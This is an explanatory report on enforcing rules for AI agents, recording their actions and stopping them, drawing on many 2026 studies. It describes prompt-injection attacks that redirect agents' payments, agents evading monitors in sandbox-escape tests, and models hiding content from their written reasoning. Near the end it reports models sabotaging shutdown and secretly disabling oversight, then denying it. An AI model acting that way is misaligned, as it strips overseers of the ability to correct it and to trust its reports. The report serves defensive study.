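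General-purpose tools are the hardest to limit. An agent that can run any Python program can delete files, send data or call a payment service without using the tools its owner meant to restrict. Yet by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to pre-approve shell commands. The most common kind of rule approves interpreters such as Python, and Anthropic regards this as practically equivalent to approving every command. Claude Code's newer automatic mode does not apply those broad rules.

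An examiner should start from the effects that matter, such as money leaving an account or data leaving a network, and ask how an agent could cause each one. A check at the account or the network boundary also covers methods that nobody thought of.

### The policy algebra and its price

An agent in a large company may fall under the platform's rules, a team's rules and the conditions on a particular service. Tripathi and colleagues define an operation that merges any two policies into one.

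| Part of the policy | Result of merging two policies |
|---|---|
| Security level | The stricter level |
| Tools | Only tools that both allow |
| Data and memory | Only what both allow |
| Budget | The smaller budget |
| Duty to save usable work before the money runs out | The stricter duty |
| Human approval | Required if either policy requires it |
| Records | Everything that either policy requires |

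Suppose the platform lets an agent spend up to $1,000 and use search and email, while the team lets it spend up to $300 and use search and a calendar, and requires a person to approve purchases. The merged policy lets the agent spend up to $300 and use search, and a person must still approve purchases. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the merged policy is always at least as strict as each original, and that it is the least restrictive policy with that property, so merging doesn't ban anything that both originals allow. The order of merging doesn't affect the result.

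To measure the tradeoff, they ran 612 multi-step traces containing 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke at least one rule, and compared their system with a more ordinary one that checks the user's role and a list of allowed tools. Their system intervened on 94.8% of the unsafe actions, against 67.1% for the ordinary one. It also intervened on 4.2% of the safe actions, against 2.1%, and completed 86.9% of the tasks, against 90.7%. That amounts to 233 more unsafe actions caught, 23 more needless interventions, and roughly four fewer finished tasks per hundred. The median check took 71 milliseconds instead of 38, a difference few users would notice.

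The 94.8% makes this trade-off look good, but it depends on how interventions were counted and how the workload was built. The 798 interventions included refusals, redirections and 121 requests for human approval. If reviewers had approved all 121 requests, the share would have been about 80%. Tripathi and colleagues also built the workload around their own rules, so a system with no rule about wasted budgets, for example, was bound to do worse. They acknowledge that further tests need repeated runs, uncertainty ranges and independently built workloads.

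The system did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox or reach the network, catching 34 of 43, because it had incomplete information about what some commands do. It missed other attempts because a document had the wrong label or an action lacked a risk tag. The proofs cover how rules are merged and can't help when a confidential file is labeled "public".

### Results against manipulated inputs

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an assistant works in a simulated bank, office, travel service or Slack workspace, and an attacker hides instructions in the material the assistant reads. With no defence, the model in the NOMOS tests carried out 46.5% of the attacks on the bank. With the gate, it carried out none in 288 trials. The model still attempted the attacker's call in 122 trials, but the gate blocked it each time.

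Yu and colleagues compared this with Progent, a system in which a model writes new rules for each user request. Attacks on Progent succeeded 5.6% of the time. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the recipient, so the rules couldn't specify the account number. The bank's policy document restricted payments to recipients the user had named or paid before, however the user phrased the request. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar pattern among undefended agents. On the banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

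When the rules are chosen also matters. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) fixes the policy before the agent sees any manipulated text. With ideal policies, none of the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded in any of the four settings. When a model selected the policy and the attacker kept adapting, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other settings. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the model and inserts the malicious call directly. Its enforcement layer still stopped most attacks; 18 succeeded in one set of 609 trials.

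Checking an agent's actions does little good if nothing acts on the result. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that enforcement cut the rate of successful attacks to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku. For Grok-4, the rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, because the audit raised warnings that the software couldn't parse. A system that blocked an action whenever it couldn't read the audit's result would presumably have stopped more attacks.

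These results support rule-based enforcement, but the zeros exclude some injected payments. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it reaches the attacker's goal. In 8 of the 288 gated bank trials, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. A second model, Llama 3.3, did this in 11 of 140 trials and sent $41,250 in total. It sent $40,000 of that in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

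The effect on ordinary work also varies widely. In the bank, the gate lowered task completion without attacks from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. In Slack, one rule had let 15 of 105 attacks through. Correcting it cut completion from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the corrected rule refused many destinations that the user hadn't named. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) defends strict rules despite such false alarms, on the grounds that they catch every violation of the stated policy. The value of that guarantee depends on how good the policy is.

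### When prose becomes the wrong rule

Companies mostly write their policies in ordinary language, and NOMOS relies on a language model to translate them into rules. One retail policy requires staff to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule blocking every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any of them. In a telecoms policy, the model turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Applied to old conversations, that rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

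Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. Simple automatic checks can catch a rule that blocks its own precondition or refers to information the tool doesn't have. In a separate run without those checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The inverted telecoms rule passed the structural checks, and only the replay exposed it.

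People make such mistakes too when they write rules by hand. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. Both the compiled rule and the one Yu and colleagues wrote by hand for comparison blocked those upgrades. Missing rules are harder to notice than wrongly blocked actions, because nobody complains about an action that went through. The compiler produced candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retailer's 12. Even when the gate works, an examiner still has to check which sentences in the policy have a corresponding rule.

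### Permitted steps, forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then proposes to send it to the auditor. The agent may use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The action breaks the user's restriction only because of where the file's contents came from. The split bank transfers in the opening section had a similar structure.

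Armesto and Kolb state formally that each step must stay within its limits, but that this is not sufficient, because the whole sequence must also meet further conditions. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not both draft and approve the same payment.

To check a sequence of actions, a monitor has to keep a record of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks the ancestry of every file. Any file the agent writes after reading the raw rows counts as descended from them, even if the agent copied nothing. In tests with two small open models, the monitor reduced the share of malicious runs that ended in a forbidden effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one model and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. With the monitor, each model completed 4 fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The monitor recognised 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier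 steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps.

This works well if the monitor sees every event. When the researchers hid some events, it recognised 51 of the 80, and refusing every uncertain case cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. When an agent uses several companies' services, the record will usually be partial because no single monitor sees all of them.

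### Approvals that nobody reads

If the rules can't settle a case, the obvious fallback is to ask a person, but people tend to stop paying attention after many such requests, which is known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in the file, even though the request looks routine.

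Anthropic's figures for Claude Code support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself because most commands are probably safe. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

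Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because it stayed the same throughout. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and because it is a model making a judgement, it doesn't offer the guarantee of a fixed rule.

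Reviewers approve fewer unsafe requests when prompts give them more relevant information. Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. With a conventional prompt, reviewers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The share fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. They still approved 24.2% with the best design, which stated the combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The difference between these last two designs may be due to chance, because the uncertainty range includes no effect. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept reviewers more alert than months of harmless prompts would.

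It makes more sense to let fixed rules settle the clear cases and save people's attention for the rest, as Hossain and colleagues suggest. The size of what people review may also matter. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

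## Recording what the agent did

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to pay a printing company's March invoice, with a limit of $500. The agent reads the invoice and asks a second agent, which specialises in payments, to pay it. The second agent sends the company $480. A week later, the finance director asks why the money left the account.

The bank statement shows only the payment. Answering the director requires a record that shows which actions belonged to the bookkeeper's task, how authority passed from the bookkeeper to the payment agent, and what led to each action. The causes matter if, for example, the payment agent took the account number from a stranger's email instead of the invoice.

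### One complete entry

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action, running from the action the model proposed to the delegation it acted under. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, require less: a time, an event identifier, a delegation identifier, the human principal, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as "read" or "share". Put together, the two lists would give roughly this entry for the invented payment:

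| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and event | 3 April, 14:05:12, event 3 |
| Principal | The bookkeeper, signed in with a staff account |
| Agent and tool | Payment agent, using the bank's payment service |
| Delegation | D-71: pay the printer once, up to $480. The office agent created it under D-70, the bookkeeper's original task |
| Proposed action | Pay $480 to the account ending 2291 |
| Policy check | Payments policy, version 6: ask a person, because the amount is over $400 |
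| Human approval | Finance manager, 14:04:50, with the text of the prompt |
| What ran | The exact call to the bank, with amount and account |
| Effect | Payment accepted, with the bank's reference number |
| Sources used | The invoice file and its hash (a fingerprint of the contents); live system, not a test |
| Software | Hashes of the agent's code and the payment tool |
| Cause | Event 2, in which the office agent read the invoice |

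The record needs separate fields for the proposed action and the action that ran, because software between the model and the bank can change what the model proposed. If a faulty tool had turned $480 into $4,800, the two fields would differ. The record takes the effect from the bank's reply, not from the agent's summary of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also want the approval to carry a signature tied to this particular payment, so that nobody can reuse the approval for another.

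Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. On synthetic logs, searching these fields for policy checks and delegations returned only relevant events. With plain text search, 1.3% of the results for policy checks and 7.7% of those for delegations were relevant.

### Two tasks, one log

Most large organisations already keep audit logs, which list who did what to which file. Many also keep traces, which put the same label on every operation that a request sets off, so engineers can follow cause and effect. Mishra and Sharad argue that neither can, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to.

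Suppose the bookkeeper gives the office agent two tasks on the same morning: pay the printer, and tell the auditor what the company spent on printing in March. The log shows that the agent read the invoice folder, read the bank statement, paid the printer and emailed the auditor. Each action has the same user, the same agent and its own trace. The log would be identical whether the agent read the bank statement to check that the company could afford the payment or to add up the spending for the auditor. If the bookkeeper had allowed access to the statement only for the auditor's question, reading it to check the payment would be a breach, and nobody could tell from the log whether that had happened.

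The general proof is short. Let $E$ be the recorded events, $R_{\text{causal}}$ the causal links between them, $\text{attr}$ their logged details, and $R_{\text{auth}}$ the true assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary logging does this:

$$F(E, R_{\text{causal}}, \text{attr}, R_{\text{auth}}) = (E, R_{\text{causal}}, \text{attr})$$

The log does not preserve $R_{\text{auth}}$, the assignment of events to delegations. With at least two events and two delegations, there are always two different assignments that produce the same log, so no method can recover the correct one from the log alone.

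The paper's result amounts to saying that nobody can read from a log what the log leaves out, which is close to a truism. It is still useful, because it means that a company can't make up for an incomplete log later by buying a better search tool. The paper's six-event example doesn't demonstrate the point, though the proof doesn't depend on the example. It assigns the events first by trace and then by tool, but the two assignments are the same because all the events in one trace use Drive and none in the other do.

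The proof assumes that the logged details contain no clue to the delegation. A company that issued a new access token for every task, and logged which token each action used, would avoid much of the difficulty. Mishra and Sharad consider a similar fix, adding a session or task number to every event, but find it too weak. One job may run across several sessions, retries open new ones, and a number alone can't show that the payment agent's authority came from the office agent's.

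### An authority graph beside an execution graph

The proposed remedy is to record two separate graphs: an execution graph, which links events by cause, and an authority graph, which links each delegation to the one it came from, so D-71 points back to D-70. Every event includes the identifier of its delegation. An investigator can then search for everything done under D-70 and its descendants, and the results will include the payment even if the payment agent ran on another system and left an unconnected trace.

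A gateway between the agents and their tools assigns the identifiers and ties each one to a signed-in principal. It doesn't accept an identifier just because an agent supplies it, since a compromised agent could then attribute its actions to somebody else's task. If an action arrives with no delegation attached, the gateway marks it as unbound, so that an investigator can tell it apart from a gap in the record. The gateway also translates each tool's own operations into common verbs, so that editing a document and committing a file both appear as "write".

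In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. When the recorded actions share an identifier, they appear as one job that went well beyond the request. But the record doesn't show why, since an agent following hidden instructions could leave the same entries as one that misunderstood its task.

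Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how badly ordinary methods group events without delegation identifiers. They tried grouping by trace, by closeness in time, and by a combination of traces, sessions and time. For each method, the table shows the median percentage of a delegation's events that it found, followed by the median number of groupings it left possible.

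| Method | Parallel reading | Several agents | Repeated retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 6%; 1 | 100%; 1 | 4%; 1 |
| Time windows | 100%; 169 | 100%; 10,856 | 100%; 130 |
| Combination | 100%; 1,543 | 100%; 107,718 | 100%; 1,107 |

Grouping by trace gave a single answer, but for parallel reading and retries that answer left out nearly all of the job. The 100% scores don't account for events wrongly included from other tasks, so putting the entire log into one group would also score 100%. The paper also attributes the figure of 10,856 groupings to one method in its text and to another, time windows, in its results table.

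The proof supports the remedy better than the simulation does. The delegation identifiers were bound to score perfectly, because the gateway that assigned them also supplied the correct answers, and actions that bypassed it didn't count. In the test with several agents, traces did well where the theory predicts trouble, because each delegation happened to produce one connected trace. They still missed at least half the events in the worst 5% of delegations.

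The overhead seems low. In a small trial with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the average entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and 95% of calls took less than 0.3 milliseconds longer. Questions that had taken 6 to 14 steps of matching and joining to answer took 1 to 3. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to rise at full scale.

Someone who wants to evade the record can use a tool that doesn't pass through the gateway. The company may notice the gap if it keeps a list of the tools it expects to see, but it will have no record of the action. They can also split a job into many small delegations. In the paper's example, ten delegations are each used to read one sensitive document, and an eleventh is used to share the contents. Each looks harmless, but all of them lead back to the same principal, so an investigator should search by person as well as by task.

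### Hash chains and their gaps

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can edit it unnoticed. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short string, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i)$$

Suppose a log's four entries record that the bookkeeper sets the task, the agent reads the invoice, it pays $4,800 by mistake, and it emails a receipt. Someone later changes the amount in the third entry to $480. An auditor who recomputes $h_3$ gets a string that doesn't match the stored one. If the person who changed the entry also replaces $h_3$, the stored $h_4$ no longer matches. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, automates this check. Its software recomputes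 the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, including whether it is a gap in the numbering or an altered entry.

But a culprit with full access can recompute every hash after the change, and the new chain will be consistent. Cutting off the end is even easier, because the first three entries still form a valid chain without the fourth.

Both tricks fail if somebody else already holds a copy of $h_4$. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest hash or deposits it with a separate trusted service. Entries made after the last deposit are still at risk, so the paper suggests a deposit after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment and one per mission in a low-risk simulator. The copy has to be outside the operator's control because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log that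 the operator runs itself still requires everyone to trust the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit their hashes, but none of the log's contents, on a public blockchain. Their recorder collects entries in batches and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets someone check one entry using a handful of hashes instead of the whole batch. In tests on synthetic workloads, the system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people. It added 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event, and depositing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

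Most companies probably don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that business partners who have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a public append-only log. A blockchain is useful when two companies have a dispute and had not already agreed on whose records to trust.

Hashes cannot reveal a payment that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start. If the recorder writes "$480" while the payment tool sends $4,800, the hash chain will protect the wrong figure from alteration. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. The remedy is a record that someone else writes, such as a bank statement, which will show $4,800. An auditor can compare the two records to find payments missing from the log and logged payments that the bank never made.

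Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, use an invented case to show why it matters who wrote a record. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March the agent sends an attachment to a press address, and its own log contains a staff member's confirmation from the chat window. The mail gateway confirms the delivery. But the firm's policy requires a grant from a separate authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment, and the server's complete log for the period contains no such grant. One such email is enough to disprove the firm's claim. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen the staff member's confirmation and might not have checked further.

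Proving the claim true is much harder than disproving it, because the auditor has to match every external email in the period to a valid grant. For another email in the same case, the server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration, so Zhao and colleagues classify the email as undecidable. This seems right, and it gives a company that wants to prove its agent behaved well a reason to preserve its logs.

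### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out of the log for practical reasons, although it appears to explain why the agent made the payment. The chain of thought varies in form between providers and versions, it can contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

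A model's written reasoning is also limited as evidence, because a bank can confirm that a payment happened but not that the model acted for the reason it wrote down. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led a monitor to treat a real environment as simulated.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports the results of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release. Many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models can solve harder problems without writing down any working, and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Models still struggled to keep content out of very long reasoning. Because they were explicitly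 told to leave content out, the tests don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's research on the same question has become less reassuring over the year. In March, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning showed. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better basic training in predicting text improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes in its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

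OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* holds that reading a model's written reasoning can still be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Actions also need interpretation. In the UK institute's tests, when models were told to escape simulated sandboxes, recent ones got past a monitor that read only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Developers may also be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training can make written reasoning more informative, though it isn't clear whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes indicators of whether this kind of monitoring still works.

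An investigator can reasonably treat the agent's reasoning as a source of leads. If it mentions an email with new bank details, the investigator should find that email. An admission in the reasoning is stronger evidence than a denial. If an agent writes "the limit is $500, so I'll split the payment", that is strong evidence against it, but the absence of such a sentence proves very little, especially now that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

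### Privacy, secrets and deletion

A record detailed enough to settle a dispute about the printer's invoice also contains bank details and the names of staff. A personal assistant's log could contain medical appointments and private messages. It may also contain passwords and access tokens, because an agent's exact calls often include them.

The simplest protection is to record less. Mishra and Sharad's gateway keeps only metadata, not prompts or the contents of files and messages. Such a log would show that the agent emailed the auditor, but not whether it sent a total or all of the company's invoices. Current guidance differs on how much to keep. Zhao and colleagues note that the minimum fields in one IETF working-group draft include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, whereas OWASP, a software-security foundation, asks for those details. OWASP seems right about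 payments, since nobody can check a payment against a mandate that names one payee unless the log records who received the money. An investigator also needs to know which password or token the agent used, and a reference number can identify it without revealing it. For other sensitive material, *AuthGuard-R* recommends encryption, access based on a person's role, and keeping only what an investigation requires.

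Deciding how long to keep the record is harder. Disputes can surface months later and some laws set minimum retention periods, but people may also ask a company to delete their data. A hash chain makes this conflict worse, because removing one entry breaks the chain.

*aiAuthZ* handles this by encrypting an entry's contents and leaving them out of the chain's hashes, which cover only the decision to allow or refuse the action and a fingerprint of the contents. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. An auditor can still verify that an action took place and what the system decided. If the printer has kept its own copy of the payment details, the auditor may also be able to use the fingerprint to check whether that copy is genuine.

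This is a good compromise, but the remaining facts can be sensitive by themselves, as when they show that someone's agent contacted a cancer clinic every Tuesday. Short, predictable contents can also be guessed, because anyone who knows the format could hash "pay the printer $1", "pay the printer $2" and so on until one matched. Mixing a random value into the contents before hashing, and erasing it with them, would prevent this, but the printer could then prove its copy genuine only if it had kept the random value too. The design can't determine whether any of this would legally count as deletion.

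A similar problem arises while the contents still exist, because an auditor may need only three entries out of a thousand. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own encryption key. Software derives a key for each batch from one master secret, then derives each entry's key from its batch key. The company hands over the keys to those three entries, which don't unlock any others, and the auditor decrypts the entries and checks them against the chain.

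The protection depends on the company's cooperation and on the auditor's restraint. If a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch. Derived keys also make deletion harder, because a destroyed key can be derived again as long as the master secret exists. To delete an entry, the company has to erase its encrypted contents, including any backups. Selective disclosure lets the company choose which entries to open first. The auditor can see that other entries exist, with their times and the tools involved, and can ask for them, but can't read them if the company refuses.

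## Stopping an agent while it is working

A log can show what an agent did, but it can't stop the agent's next action. Suppose a retailer recalls a faulty kettle and uses an AI agent to refund the buyers. The agent sends two $50 payments a second, and an employee notices that some refunds are going to people who never bought the kettle.

Somebody has to decide whether the mistake is serious enough to interrupt thousands of legitimate refunds. The system has to authenticate whoever gives the order to stop, because otherwise any outsider could disrupt the business. The retailer then stops the model so it proposes no more payments, revokes the agent's credentials so the bank refuses further requests, and stops any sub-agents.

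Some refunds will be half finished. The bank may have sent the money while the retailer's ledger still lists the customer as unpaid. An agent that restarted from that ledger would pay the customer twice. Staff have to complete or cancel each of these refunds. Then they confirm that the payments have stopped, preferably by asking the bank, since the agent's own report may be wrong.

"Stop" can mean four things here. A pause suspends the task and keeps its state, so the agent can resume later. A halt ends the run. Revocation removes the agent's access to an account but may leave the program running, perhaps with access to other accounts. Reversal undoes what the agent has already done, which here means getting money back from strangers. The retailer would probably do best to pause the agent immediately, because a pause is easy to undo if the alarm is false, and then decide whether to take any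 of the other steps.

### How much money gets through

The exposure after a decision to stop is the amount the agent can still pay out before the stop takes effect:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{action rate} \times \text{delay} \times \text{value per action}$$

The kettle figures are illustrative. If the bank accepts the agent's access token until it expires, and the token stays valid for five minutes, the agent can send another 2 × 300 × $50 = $30,000. If the bank instead checks on every call whether the retailer has revoked the token, and the revocation takes two seconds to reach the bank, the agent can send another 2 × 2 × $50 = $200.

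The delay before staff decide to stop the agent can cost more. If they took ten minutes to notice the problem, the agent would already have paid out $60,000, though some of that would have gone to the right people. A spending cap limits the loss from both delays, because an agent with $5,000 left in its budget can't pay out more than that, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

If the bank checks every call with the service that lists revoked tokens and that service goes down, the bank must either refuse every agent or risk accepting a revoked token. The formula also helps little when one action does all the damage, such as emailing the customer database to a stranger. Requiring approval before the email is sent would help more than stopping the agent quickly afterwards.

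### Six places to intervene

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides most of the difficulty of stopping an agent. Perez identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agent. Different companies often control them, and a halt at any one of them leaves something behind.

| Place | Who typically controls it | What can continue after a halt |
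|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools | Company using the agent | The program may retry or find another tool |
| Server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program may start again elsewhere |
| Servers running the model | Model provider | The program and any tool calls already sent |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing operations, since export controls cover only the acquisition of chips |
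| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects in other systems; logs may be corrupted |

None of these halts would recover a refund that had already reached a stranger's account.

The retailer can cut off the payments without the model's cooperation by revoking the payment credential or closing the account, because the program that carries out the model's output is conventional software. But the retailer has to know which credentials exist. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers, advises organisations to list an AI system's accounts, keys and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong.

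Halting the wrong part of a system can also affect far too many people. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The retailer would have a similar problem if it could stop the refunds only by asking the model's provider to shut down the model.

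### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Suppose the refund agent has started one sub-agent to send payments and another to email customers. Each may be a separate program with its own credential and queue of work. Terminating the parent doesn't terminate them unless someone has built a mechanism to do it. Without one, the payment sub-agent becomes an orphan and keeps working through its queue. If its job includes restarting failed programs, it may start the parent again.

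Expiry times don't necessarily solve this. Suppose the parent's token expires at 12:05. At 12:04 it gives the payment sub-agent a five-minute token, which lasts until 12:09. At 12:08 the sub-agent does the same for a helper, whose token lasts until 12:13. The chain can go on indefinitely, even though no token lasts more than five minutes. The system can prevent this by applying attenuation to time, so that a sub-agent's token never outlasts its parent's. Revoking the parent's token should also revoke every token that descends from it.

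Another safeguard is to make each sub-agent's authority depend on a regular signal from a supervising system, so that the sub-agent stops if the signal does. Perez quotes a similar rule from an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, under which a driver whose train set off a warning detonator on the track had to stop and then treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. But a brief network fault would also stop the retailer's legitimate refunds.

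These methods work best when one company runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation can no longer reach every agent on its own once its agents work in an environment it shares with others, and that no central authority governs agents on the open internet. If another company runs the payment sub-agent, the retailer can withdraw the authority it delegated and ask that company to halt the program. Whether the payments stop depends on that company and on the bank.

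### Who may order a stop

An agent that obeys every stop command is also dangerous. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

The rules for stopping older machines give some idea of how to divide this power. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. A refinery is harder to stop safely, so California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown but leaves the order to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. The retailer could similarly let many employees pause refunds but restrict revocation and deletion to a few people, with stronger authentication. A mistaken pause would delay refunds by a few minutes, which seems acceptable if it lets the person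 who first sees a problem act on it.

Outsiders have less power to stop an agent. A customer or rival company might ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Perez argues that courts can stop large, visible harms but mostly act after the damage is done. They also need a claimant who has noticed the harm and can afford to sue. If an injunction took one day to obtain, an agent working at the kettle agent's speed would make 172,800 payments, worth $8.64 million, before the court stopped it.

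The order may also bind the wrong party, since a court can order the retailer to stop using the agent when another company controls the program that is still sending payments. A company can also delete data as ordered and still keep a model trained on it. In its case against Everalbum, a photo company, the US Federal Trade Commission therefore ordered the deletion of models as well as biometric data. But it relied on the company's sworn statement of compliance, because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy of a model remains.

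Regulators can sometimes act faster. After two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. But it needed statutory power to do this, and many officials have less power. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks. Even the EU AI Act, which requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, doesn't specify who may order a deployment suspended or on what evidence.

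Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to keep the ability to stop an agent wherever a halt is possible, and an emergency public power over infrastructure. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have access to evidence. Perez also proposes backup channels and measures to repair the damage when a stop fails.

The argument that stopping an agent is mainly a legal problem rests partly on Perez's survey of reported AI incidents. Perez had two AI models classify each incident separately and resolved their disagreements by rules set in advance. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. In 632 of those 972, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or the authority to carry it out. Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632.

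The result is reversed for agentic systems, where the missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 such incidents. Perez acknowledges this difference, but it weakens the claim that stopping is "not, at bottom, an engineering problem" for the systems that matter most here. Even this evidence has limited bearing on software like the refund agent, because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The large share of legal gaps also depends on counting deepfakes and similar content among them. The database probably misses many successful stops, because an agent that someone halts before it does harm rarely makes the news.

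### Small steps with no obvious alarm

A person with the authority to stop an agent still needs a reason to do so. Perez argues that the common failure in realistic settings is gradual drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it does something unacceptable. The refund agent might start by refunding people who bought the kettle, move on to people who bought a similar one, and eventually pay anyone who has complained, though no single payment would look alarming.

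The evidence that monitors can detect drift is encouraging. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But if each of the refund agent's steps were a payment, 3.7 steps would take less than two seconds. Nobody could read the warning in that time, so software would have to pause the agent and let a person decide whether to resume it.

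People can also misunderstand alarms. Before a toxic release killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms, which staff attributed to a common, long-standing fault. Whoever supervises the refund agent could make the same mistake if the monitor often raises false alarms.

### Will the agent comply?

Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, even when told to allow it. Perez also cites experiments in which models secretly disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and denied it when confronted.

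The models may simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks. The shutdown tests give this explanation some support, because models in those tests sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish an assigned task. A more worrying explanation is that models have learned to avoid supervision. The false denials fit this better, though models also misreport their work for more ordinary reasons. Testing whether models disable monitoring that doesn't interfere with their task would help distinguish the two explanations, since persistence alone wouldn't account for that behavior.

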